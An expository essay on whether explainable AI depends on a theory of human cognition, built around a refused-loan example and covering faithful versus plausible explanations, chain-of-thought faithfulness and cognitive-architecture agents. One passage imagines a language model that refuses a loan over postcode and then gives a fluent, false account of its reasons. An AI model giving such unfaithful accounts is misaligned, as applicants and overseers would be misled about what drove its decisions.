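# Whether explainable AI depends on a prior scientific theory of human cognition

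## What it means for a machine to explain its own reasoning

Explainable AI is research on making AI systems' decisions understandable to people. It dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN. Interest revived in the 2010s, when machine learning spread and DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded a programme on the subject. Some researchers have since asked whether a machine can properly explain its own reasoning before science has explained how people reason. The answer depends a good deal on what "explain" means.

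### A refused loan

When a bank's computer model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why, whoever answers has to find out what the model computed, put that into words, and make the applicant understand it. Doing one of these tasks well doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard, a formula that awards points for factors such as income, length of residence and age of car, and approves everyone above a cut-off. Arithmetic is then enough to find what it computed. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit refusals, describes one method. The bank compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and picks the factors with the largest shortfall. If those people averaged 30 points for length of residence, this applicant got 10, and every other gap is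 smaller, then length of residence comes first on the list.

A US bank's notice to a loan applicant may simply read "length of residence", and the bank need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. It must name the factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan. An applicant can therefore receive a true answer in plain English and still not understand the decision.

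European law goes further. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the system used them (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might help. A newer EU directive on consumer credit also gives borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit check (copy on Lawplayer). Member states were to apply it from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

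The research literature divides the work similarly. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer the field, distinguishes the process of identifying causes and selecting among them, the resulting explanation, and the social process of communicating it. On Miller's account, extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is not yet explaining. Miller also thought that finding the causes was in many cases the easiest part of the problem, which is true of the scorecard but much less true of the systems that many banks would now like to use.

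Explanations are hard to get across because "why?" is an incomplete question. The applicant may want to know why the bank said no rather than yes, why it refused this application when it approved a neighbour's, or why it refused this year after lending last year. Each question needs a different answer. The right level of detail also depends on the recipient. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a parent. The report therefore treats an explanation's accuracy and its intelligibility to the recipient as separate requirements. It also separates both from the accuracy of the decision, since a bank can correctly explain a mistaken refusal.

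### Faithful and plausible explanations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. Unlike the scorecard, it has no rules written by a person, and its weights do not read like rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal parts to find which computations produce its behaviour. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers piece by piece. Many language models write out some reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought.

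A self-explanation is an account of a system's reasoning that the system itself produces. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. For example, a language model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode but, when asked why, write a fluent paragraph citing the applicant's short residence. That explanation would be plausible but not faithful. A complete printout of the network's calculations would contain nothing false, but no applicant could use it.

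Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausible explanations, which people find convincing, with faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model reached its decision. The paper is often cited for this distinction. One of their examples is a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to produce text about the model's decisions. The component learns what people accept as an explanation, but nothing in its training makes the text reflect how the model reached its decision. People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

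An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in its input when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. In forward simulation, a test Jacovi and Goldberg take from earlier work, a person sees the input and the explanation and has to predict the AI's output. This comes closer to testing faithfulness because it measures whether the explanation carries information about the system's behaviour, but a person could predict the output correctly and still be wrong about its cause.

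Language models make the problem worse because they are good at sounding convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their self-explanations as plausible by default, and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness. Probably no method can produce a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

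### Reasons that come before and reasons that come after

With the scorecard, the bank takes the explanation directly from the reasoning, because the points in the letter are the points that decided the case. With an opaque model, the bank usually constructs an explanation afterwards. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a popular technique for this called LIME. Applied to the loan, it would generate many near-copies of the applicant, with slightly more income or a slightly shorter residence, and record the network's decision on each. It would then fit a simple linear formula to those decisions and take the formula's weights as the reasons. Strictly, these are the formula's reasons, and they are the network's only so far as the formula imitates the network well for applicants similar to this one.

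Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, so an explanation read off a model's workings shouldn't be assumed more reliable than one constructed afterwards. Researchers once thought that attention, the part of a language model that weighs some words of the input more heavily than others, directly showed the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on this.

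A model's chain of thought can shape its answer, but it does not have to. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the possible orders of decision and explanation as probabilities. Let x be the loan application, y the decision and z the explanation. A model that decides first draws y from p(y | x) and then writes z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation cannot have influenced the decision. A model that explains first writes z from p(z | x) and then draws y from p(y | x, z). Chain of thought follows this explain-first order. But if the model would have been just as likely to refuse the loan whatever it had written, then p(y | x, z) is the same as p(y | x), and the written reasoning did not affect the decision. Sun also notes that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalise an answer after the fact. Because nobody can observe a model's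 true reasoning directly and compare the text with it, researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

One possible reason to ask a model about its reasoning, rather than leave the matter to outsiders with better instruments, is that the model might have privileged access to its own workings. Its reports would then contain information that an outside observer could not infer equally well from its behaviour. Whether language models have such access is an empirical question.

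### Where a theory of human thinking could come in

A scientific theory of human cognition would be a tested account of how people remember, infer, decide and speak, precise enough to predict what they will do. Researchers often express such an account as a cognitive model, a mathematical or computational description of the processes behind a behaviour. They can make cognitive models of machines too. A more ambitious approach is to build a cognitive architecture, a program that embodies a theory of the mind's fixed structure. The best-known examples are ACT-R and Soar.

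A comprehensive theory would explain all of human thinking, including memory, reasoning, language and learning, with the same set of mechanisms. It would have to cover how an experienced loan officer recalls earlier borrowers, weighs a short residence against a good salary, learns from defaults and words a refusal. A simplifying theory captures the main regularities of thinking, or of one part of it, and leaves out the rest. Miller's survey contains something like a simplifying theory of how people explain things: they ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they pick out one or two causes from a long list. This covers very little of the mind, but a bank could use it in drafting its refusal letter.

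Either sort of theory goes beyond the intuition of the people who build the system. Miller complains that most work in explainable AI relies on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Everyone in the debate assumes some idea of what people are like, but they disagree about how much of that idea has to come from science.

A theory of human cognition could guide the design of the reasoner. A bank might build a system that goes through a loan application in the steps a human expert would take, hoping that an accurate record of those steps would already make sense to people. A theory could also supply the vocabulary for describing the reasoning. A network contains only numbers, so writing that the model "considered" the applicant's history or "concluded" that repayment was unlikely borrows words from human psychology, and it is fair to ask what in the machine those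 words refer to. People still seem to want them. Miller reports an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and so expect the kind of explanation they would get for human behaviour.

The remaining place where a theory of human cognition might matter is in fitting the explanation to the person it is for. In its commentary, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons that a lender must give for refusing credit, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The bureau cites no theory of cognition to support this claim about human minds.

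These places are independent of each other. Someone could think that the letter to the applicant needs good psychology and the credit model needs none, or could want a model that reasons like a human but not care much about the wording of the letter.

### What "depends on" can mean

The claim that explainable AI depends on a theory of human cognition also comes in different strengths. In the strongest version, the theory is logically necessary, so nothing could count as a machine's explanation of its reasoning without one. A single faithful explanation that its listener understood and that owed nothing to such a theory would refute this. In a weaker version, explanation without the theory is conceivable, but in practice research will keep failing until the theory exists. No single example could settle that, so the evidence has to come from the record of what people have built with and without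 such theories. A still weaker version is that a theory would make explanations better or easier to produce. Hardly anyone would deny that it might, so the question is how much it would help.

Whether explainable AI needs a theory of cognition also depends on what counts as a proper explanation. If a lender only has to give an accurate reason for refusing credit, such as "length of residence", lenders that use scorecards can already do this without a theory of the mind. The case for needing some psychology is stronger if the applicant must understand how the data led to the refusal. An opaque model adds a further difficulty, because the lender must first find out how the model used the data.

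Some researchers hold that a machine can properly explain its own reasoning only after science has explained how people think. Others hold that a simpler, partial theory would make such explanations easier to build but is not required. Still others hold that explainable AI needs no theory of human thinking.

Few authors fully defend the strongest claim, that explainable AI must wait for a scientific theory of human cognition. More often, the claim follows from premises that a writer holds for other reasons, for instance that an explanation must follow the pattern of human reasoning and that nobody yet knows what that pattern is. A writer who states both premises has not stated the conclusion, and it should not be attributed to them. Liao and Varshney, for example, claim only that theories of human cognition are useful, writing that they "can offer conceptual tools". Miller goes further and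 says that a strong understanding of how people explain seems "almost essential". But Miller is referring to existing research on the psychology of explanation, and wants AI researchers to start reading it.

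## The view that a theory of human thinking must come first

Proponents of this view argue that explaining a decision means giving reasons for it in terms a person can follow. Those terms come from the way people think, and a system that does not work in those terms has no such reasons to report. They conclude that researchers need a theory of how people think before they can build a machine that explains itself.

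A bank's neural network, for example, may have no step that corresponds to the thought "this applicant moves house too often to be a reliable borrower". If it doesn't, an employee who gives that reason in the refusal letter is making it up.

The people closest to this view each defend part of the argument. Roger Schank, who worked on AI at Yale and Northwestern, linked explanation to human understanding. The cognitive scientists Sergei Nirenburg and Marjorie McShane argue that machine-learned systems cannot explain themselves and that agents modelled on human knowledge can. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, gave a related warning about systems that learn.

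### Explanation as part of understanding

In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) recalled wondering in the 1970s what it meant to do AI. His answer was to build theories, and programs that embodied them, "in the attempt to understand the nature of mind". In the abstract of the magazine version, he defined AI as a machine's attempt to explain the behaviour of the human system it models. He had little interest in chess programs that won by searching enormous numbers of moves, because he saw no sign that they worked like human players, who understand the game and can explain their strategies.

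He also thought that people explain things to themselves all the time. Schank and Leake (1989) proposed that people who meet something new often remember an old explanation and adapt it to fit. They designed programs to do the same with "explanation patterns", which store the reasoning behind earlier explanations.

*AQUA* (Ram, 1993) describes a program of this kind, also called AQUA, that read news stories. In one story, Israeli troops captured a 16-year-old Lebanese boy hours before he was due to carry out a suicide car bombing. The stock explanation for such an attack was religious fanaticism, but this boy came from a secular family and spent his free time riding a motorcycle and playing pinball. AQUA treated the failed expectation as an anomaly and formed the question of why the boy would have agreed to the bombing. It then retrieved stored explanation patterns, tried them on the case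 and looked for evidence in the text. In the story, a terrorist group had blackmailed the boy by threatening his parents.

AQUA also has to work out why it expected a fanatic, so that it can correct the piece of knowledge behind the error. This is the best support in Schank's tradition for linking explanation to understanding. AQUA uses the same machinery to explain the boy's behaviour and its own mistake, so a system that understands stories this way already has explanations to give.

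Neither Schank nor Ram waited for a finished theory of the mind, though. Ram read stories aloud to people, noted the questions they asked, and sorted the questions by their function in understanding the story. He offered the result as a plausible model of human readers. Schank conceded in 1991 that researchers did not know everything about the mind, but said they had to try to build large working systems anyway. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) wrote that little was known about how the mind works and that AI researchers model the parts they do understand. He believed that AI should learn from people, which is a weaker claim than that it must wait for psychology.

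### Where the terms come from

Whether an explanation must give reasons that a person can follow depends partly on how "explanation" is defined. The bare notice that American regulators accept from lenders might not give such reasons, and anyone satisfied with it can reject the argument at its first step, though most people who want explanations from machines probably want more than such a notice.

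The claim that the terms come from how people think can mean two things. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical urgent-care clinic that uses a simple score to decide which chest-pain patients should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein measured in the blood) adds 1, and being over 65 adds half a point. A clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. If the blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and a nurse can tell the doctor that the patient qualifies because of the abnormal trace and raised troponin.

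Those terms come from cardiology and the clinic's routines, and nobody needed a theory of how cardiologists reason to choose them. They come from how people think only in the weak sense that the doctor can think in them. The stronger reading, that the terms must come from an account of thinking itself, is more plausible when a system reasons through many steps and the listener wants to know what it considered, what it ruled out and what it was trying to find out. Those words describe mental activities, and they don't apply to anything the clinic's score does.

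The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that a system that does not work in human terms has no such reasons to report. If that premise is false, engineers can train a system by whatever method works best and translate its workings into human terms afterwards, which Nirenburg and McShane think is impossible.

### The robots that looked for lost keys

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explaining*, argue that most current AI systems are black boxes whose workings nobody can explain in normal human terms. They accuse explainable AI researchers of avoiding this problem by redefining "explanation" to include after-the-fact rationales that may not be faithful to how the system works. They expect generative AI to remain unexplainable.

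Their alternative is a family of programs called Language-Endowed Intelligent Agents, or LEIAs. The group writes that LEIAs can explain what they do because their design rests on "human-inspired computational cognitive modeling". McShane and Nirenburg (2024), in *Agents in the Long Game of AI*, recommend building the agent inside a cognitive architecture first and then adding selected machine-learning components.

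*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent. The agent stores a model of the world containing 9,000 concepts, a dictionary that defines about 25,000 senses of English words and phrases using those concepts, and profiles of the roles, skills and preferences of the people and robots on its team. An upper layer uses this knowledge to interpret requests, choose goals and make plans. A lower layer moves the robot and avoids collisions. The paper compares the two layers to the slow and fast thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people.

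The demonstration takes place in a simulated apartment where a man called Danny has lost his keys. He is elsewhere and types a request for help to a ground vehicle, which leads a two-robot team that includes a drone. Both robots translate his sentence into a formal structure made of concepts from the stored model. These concepts, unlike English words, have only one meaning each. Because the vehicle has a helper, it adds a collaborative activity to its agenda.

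Before the search can start, the plan for finding lost objects requires the kind of object, its appearance and where someone last saw it. Danny's request supplied only the first, so the vehicle asks him for the other two, one at a time. It then proposes a search to the drone, which separately runs much of the same reasoning and agrees. The robots search the apartment zone by zone and report to each other after each one. When the vehicle finds the keys, it stops, tells the drone and then tells Danny. The system words the two messages differently because the robots use compass directions ("north of the couch") and most people prefer "behind the couch".

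Throughout the run, panels on the screen show how each robot has interpreted the words and images it received, its agenda, and a list of "thoughts", which are English versions of reasoning the program carries out in its formal language. If Danny wondered why the vehicle had asked where he last saw the keys, he could read that its plan required this information and it did not have it, which is in fact why it asked. As with the bank's scorecard, the explanation comes straight from the reasoning, but the reasoning has many more steps.

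The group deliberately leaves some abilities unexplained. They consider it pointless to ask a robot how it extends its arm or keeps its balance, since nobody expects a person to answer such questions either. They treat the raw stage of perception the same way as motor control, and they use machine learning for both. The panels also omit how the robots search a space.

This division is reasonable for balance but less so for searching and seeing. Danny might well ask why the vehicle drove past the couch twice, and the panels would not show the reason. If the learned recognition software mistook the keys for a toy, the panel would show that the robot had seen a toy, but not why. In medicine or on a road, people may want an explanation for this kind of error most.

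*Explaining Explaining* reports no test of whether the panels help anyone. A later experiment by the same group, reported in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026), measured something else. It gave the agent a ship-repair task in which a mechanic reports that an engine is overheating. The agent searches its stored model for causes, finds a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat, and reports each with a probability of 0.5. Anyone can trace each suggestion to its entry in the model.

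The researchers then replaced the agent's upper layer with six language models in turn. The models did not consistently check whether they had the information they needed before acting, even when the researchers gave them the agent's procedures in plain English. The researchers concluded that the models failed because of their architecture, not because they lacked knowledge. These results are evidence about the models' reliability, measured against the agent's own behaviour. They do not show whether the agent's explanations are better than a language model's, or whether a model has reasons to report.

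Giving a program all this knowledge takes a lot of work. Schank's company built a program that only read international bank-transfer messages, and he estimated that it took around thirty man-years, on top of the earlier research.

### McCarthy's warning and Saba's two agents

Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, defends the same premise on logical grounds in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog. He begins with McCarthy, who by Saba's account said several times that people who insisted on methods such as neural networks might build some kind of AI, but that even its designers would not understand how it worked.

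McCarthy (2004) made a milder claim in a set of lecture slides. If researchers reached human-level AI through logic, he wrote, they would have come to understand how to represent the information needed to achieve goals, but a learning or evolutionary system might reach that level "without the understanding".

Saba illustrates the point with two agents that each compute 3 × (5 + 2). The first, AG1, contains explicit definitions of addition as counting up from one number by the other, and of multiplication as repeated addition. It adds 5 and 2 to get 7, then adds three sevens to get 21. It can give those steps as its explanation, and the same definitions work for other numbers. The second, AG2, has learned from a huge number of worked examples. Saba compares its memory to a fuzzy lookup table in which it finds the most similar example and returns an answer. It may well return 21, but it cannot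 explain why.

Saba assumes that training makes AG2 a lookup table. If it does, Saba is right that there is nothing more to explain about how AG2 adds. But a network might instead learn a general procedure for adding, which could then be described. Finding out which it has learned requires looking inside the network.

Moreover, AG1 contains a theory of arithmetic but no theory of people. Most adults who see 3 × 7 remember the answer, so in this respect AG2 is more like a person than AG1. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy himself distinguished two routes to that goal. One was to simulate the human intellect, which would require success in psychology and neurophysiology. The other, which he took, was to understand the problems that the world presents and write programs to solve them. He added in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that AI researchers are free to use methods that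 nobody has observed in people.

McCarthy's warning is therefore a reason to want an explicit theory of the task, which is a weaker requirement than a theory of human cognition. A bank could meet the weaker requirement by stating explicitly why borrowers default, without explaining how loan officers think.

Saba also predicted that neural networks would never plan or reason, whatever their size. His evidence included a sliding-tile puzzle that OpenAI's first reasoning model could not solve. Later models can both plan and reason. His claim about explanation should be judged separately, because only one of his two reasons for it has been weakened.

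He argued that understanding, explanation and generalisation go together, so a system that cannot understand or explain cannot solve unfamiliar problems either. Neural networks now solve many unfamiliar problems, so either they have something like understanding and may have something to explain, or they generalise without it and the three do not go together.

Saba also argues that a network breaks each input into many small numerical features that mean nothing on their own, so nobody can trace the output back to the original parts. Researchers can answer this objection only by finding parts of a network that correspond to recognisable concepts and showing that those parts produce the output, not by improving performance. Even then they need care because, as Pafla and colleagues point out, the person doing the explaining has often supplied the concepts that seem to belong to the model.

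### Human vocabulary without a science of mind

Even if learned systems have no reasons to report, it does not follow that a theory of human thinking must come first, because programmers can build human terms into a system without one. The key-finding robots have goals, plans, helpers and missing information, and people talked about all of these long before psychology existed. The vehicle's explanation is true because the program checks for missing information and that check triggers the question.

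*Belief–desire–intention* agents, another example, are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings, update a set of beliefs, choose what to do and act. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, which AI researchers adapted in the 1990s. Such an agent could report which belief and intention led it to enter the kitchen. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues generate robots' explanations by combining a formal set of concepts, which keeps the explanations consistent and tied to the task, with a language model that makes them fluent. It isn't obvious that either part requires a prior theory from cognitive science.

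Nirenburg and McShane's group call the theoretical groundwork for their agents' explanations "quite mature", and they do not ask anyone to wait before building explainable AI. They admit that fitting an explanation to a particular person is difficult. A doctor, for example, has to guess how much a patient knows, wants to know and can take in. But they expect simplified solutions to be useful even for this problem.

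The best reply is that everyday vocabulary may describe human thinking badly. Schank (2008), in *AI?*, observed that people speak without knowing how they do it, and that they usually work out the reasons for their behaviour afterwards. If a programmer labels part of a program's memory "goal", people who hear its explanations will expect it to behave like a human goal, for instance to persist after a setback or give way to something more urgent. If it doesn't, they will predict the system's behaviour wrongly, even though everything the explanation mentions is in the program. What people expect of a goal, and how goals work in people, are questions for psychology.

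That may hardly matter when the task is finding keys, but it matters more when the system imitates an expert. Schank argued that expert systems failed because they relied on rules that experts could consciously state. He noted that experts get faster as they learn more, while the programs got slower as their builders added rules. The designers of NEOMYCIN, a successor to the medical program MYCIN, tried to do better by modelling how doctors actually diagnose.

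This reply is a good argument for studying the particular kind of thinking a system is supposed to imitate, but it does not show that anyone needs a comprehensive theory. To show that, a defender would have to add something like the psychologist Allen Newell's case for building one.

Schank's observation is also a problem for the view's main premise. If people mostly work out their reasons afterwards, their explanations do not come directly from the thinking they describe. Either people cannot properly explain themselves, or a proper explanation can use terms that played no part in the original thinking. In the latter case, a learned system might also be able to give a proper explanation, provided that its account of its behaviour was true.

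## The view that a simpler theory would make explanation easier

People who take this view expect a simplifying theory, once somebody has one, to make self-explaining machines easier to build. They do not want to wait for a comprehensive theory of human thinking.

The designers of a bank's refusal letters, for instance, have to decide how many reasons to give, which ones, and whom to compare the applicant with. They could settle this by trial and error on real applicants, but they would have to start again whenever the bank changed its model. A few well-tested generalisations about what people want to know when they ask why would let them rule out many of the options at the start. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, preferred small theories of this kind.

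### A short vocabulary

People explain their choices by citing what they wanted, believed and preferred. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses this finding from psychology to make belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents explain their actions. Each explanation is a set of desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences for one option over another.

In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann if she is there, or from a shop if it pays. It picks up its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. When a user asks why it took its own card, the explanation has six parts: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

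If the user asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two items remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The program finds them with a simple rule. It stores the agent's goals as a tree, with "get coffee" at the top and single actions at the bottom. Let X be the action and F the alternative the user has in mind. The program drops any goal above both X and F, because a shared goal cannot explain the difference between them. It keeps what bears on the choice where the branches to X and F split, and what lies below the split on X's side. It also drops the conditions for earlier steps, assuming that someone who asks about X saw nothing odd before it.

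Winikoff tested the rule on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation passed about ten items.

The results with people were less clear. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But they felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received a full explanation.

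People liked some of the contrastive explanations less, including one about flipping a pancake. The program compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had never considered tossing it. The rule for dropping details works only if the program can identify which alternative the listener has in mind.

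### Predicting what people will understand

A theory can also save work if it predicts, before any testing, which systems people will understand. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if it is based on a single idea rather than a combination of several, the idea readily occurs to them, and they apply it in the same way as the algorithm.

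They classified 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts by these conditions and then tested them on 1,250 people. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time otherwise. Guessing would give 50%. Complexity mattered little. People did well with a large language model that scored posts for writing quality, and badly with a simple formula that hardly anyone thought of, based on the proportion of punctuation marks that were commas.

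This is a good result for such a short theory, but it concerns algorithms rather than explanations. Participants saw what the algorithm did without being told why. Some also predicted well with the wrong idea. For instance, they looked at retweets when the algorithm counted likes, which worked because popular posts tend to have many of both. Quantitative theories of the listener, including the one DARPA's programme attempted, are meant to predict the effect of explanations.

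### What Miller's survey offers a designer

The fullest case for working with partial knowledge is Miller's survey, which first circulated in 2017 and draws on more than 250 publications. Together they do not form a theory of the mind, and the philosophers it cites do not even agree on what a cause is. Some hold that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, and others that it is a physical transfer of energy. A designer can use much of what psychologists have learned about explanation without settling that dispute.

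Miller considers the most important finding to be that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it did not happen. Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies small creatures in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it can answer that the creature has six legs and spiders have eight. If the user asks why it said "fly" rather than "beetle", it should mention the number of eyes, because both have six legs. A designer therefore needs to find out what the user expected instead. The program can then answer without listing, or even identifying, every cause.

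People also select which causes to mention. Miller cites a short story about a fatal car crash, used in a well-known experiment, that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but readers mention only a few. They favour causes that are unusual, deliberate or under someone's control. People find "faulty seals" a better explanation for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed both, but people prefer the seals because every shuttle launch has oxygen and few have faulty seals. A program with a long list of true causes could rank them in the same way.

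Statistics alone rarely satisfy people who want an explanation. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students got about 50%. Similarly, "applicants like you often default" is a poor reason for a bank to give unless the bank also says what about those applicants leads to default.

Finally, people explain things as part of a conversation and follow its ordinary rules: be truthful, be relevant, and say no more than the other person needs. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. When they believed their listener already knew about George's character, they explained the assault by the circumstances. When they believed the listener already knew the circumstances, they explained it by his character. Extra detail can also do harm. People predicting a student's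 grades from his weekly hours of study made less extreme predictions when researchers added irrelevant facts about him. Adding irrelevant facts about the applicant to a refusal letter could similarly weaken the reason that matters.

### The refused loan, worked through

Suppose the bank's scorecard has only three factors and the bank approves everyone who scores above 60. An applicant scores 50. The table shows her points alongside those of three possible comparison cases.

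| | Income | Length of residence | Age of car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 25 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Average of people who only just passed | 20 | 30 | 12 | 62 |
| Her neighbour | 45 | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| Applicant a year ago | 25 | 10 | 30 | 65 |

If she wants to know why the bank refused her when it accepts other borrowers, the answer is her short residence, the only factor on which she falls below people who narrowly passed. If she wants to know why it accepted her neighbour, the answer is income. If she wants to know why she qualified last year but not now, the answer is that her car is older. All three answers are faithful, but a letter that answered a different question from hers would leave her as puzzled as before.

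The bank could ask her which comparison she has in mind. If it can't, Miller suggests comparing her with the normal case. The US regulator's method does roughly this when it compares applicants with people who only just passed. The bank can leave out what she already knows, such as when she moved, but not that the system counts a recent move against her. She may then ask what would have been enough. She needed 11 more points, and a newer car could have added 15.

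To do all this, the bank must already know what its model computed, but it needs no account of how her mind works beyond a few patterns in what people ask.

The same findings could help a bank to deceive her. People tend to prefer simple explanations even when they are less likely to be true. In an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants often attributed a patient's symptoms to a single disease when figures they had seen made a combination of diseases more probable. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to trust a system or act usefully, which would mean choosing a plausible explanation over a faithful one. A theory of what people accept can safely be used to choose among true causes, but somebody has to check separately that the causes are true.

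### When a simplification misleads

A true and simple answer can still leave people with a false belief. The applicant who hears that a newer car would have got her the loan may conclude that her car was the main reason for the refusal, although it does not explain why she was refused and other people only just passed.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found people making this mistake. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI system that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. One explanation showed the smallest changes that would have raised the applicant's score to the required level. Seven of the nine concluded that the factors in it had mattered most, which does not follow. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, quotes a participant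 who praised this type of explanation for showing which attributes were more influential.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because people can interpret them correctly only if they know something the explanation leaves out. Their interviewees made assumptions about how the explanation worked and reasoned from those, and seldom said that the information they wanted was missing.

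More information did not reliably help. The researchers showed participants three types of explanation side by side, which together answered every question in the interview. Many participants stuck with their favourite and either ignored the others or treated them as confirmation. Participants also often made the same mistake as before when a chatbot supplied the right explanation for each question.

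The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation cannot answer a question and says why, before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. Its design drew on research on learning, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily if a text states it, explains why it is wrong and supplies the correct idea. A modest finding from psychology thus helped correct a fault in simple but incomplete explanations, which is the kind of help that supporters of this view expect from a simplifying theory.

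People also differ in the explanations they prefer. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested two of Miller's main findings, that people want contrasts and only a few causes. They gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, including a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six styles of explanation. Overall, people ranked a complete list of causes highest, which is not what one would expect from Miller's findings. For the loan refusal, however, the most popular styles described what would have changed the decision or compared the applicant with someone who got the loan.

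Among the participants who wrote about comparisons, 13 disliked all comparisons and 14 disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. A bank that always used the most popular style of explanation would annoy some applicants. Other participants judged an explanation by whether it mentioned the factor they already thought important, such as income.

Ahn and Alikhani studied people's preferences but did not test what anyone had understood. People may like a complete list and still find it hard to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and satisfied them less. The evidence fits a theory that gives designers a good first guess, which they then have to adjust for the situation and the person. Popowski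 and colleagues concede that their own theory has this limit, since they count an algorithm as understandable if it meets their conditions for the largest group in a population, and individuals may differ.

### Whether theory or method comes first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that explainability research mostly did not start with theory. They write that the field "largely inverted the natural research order" by building methods before settling what they were for or how to judge them.

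To support this, they collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. This check was small, but a 12% error rate would not overturn such a lopsided result. However, the sample excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

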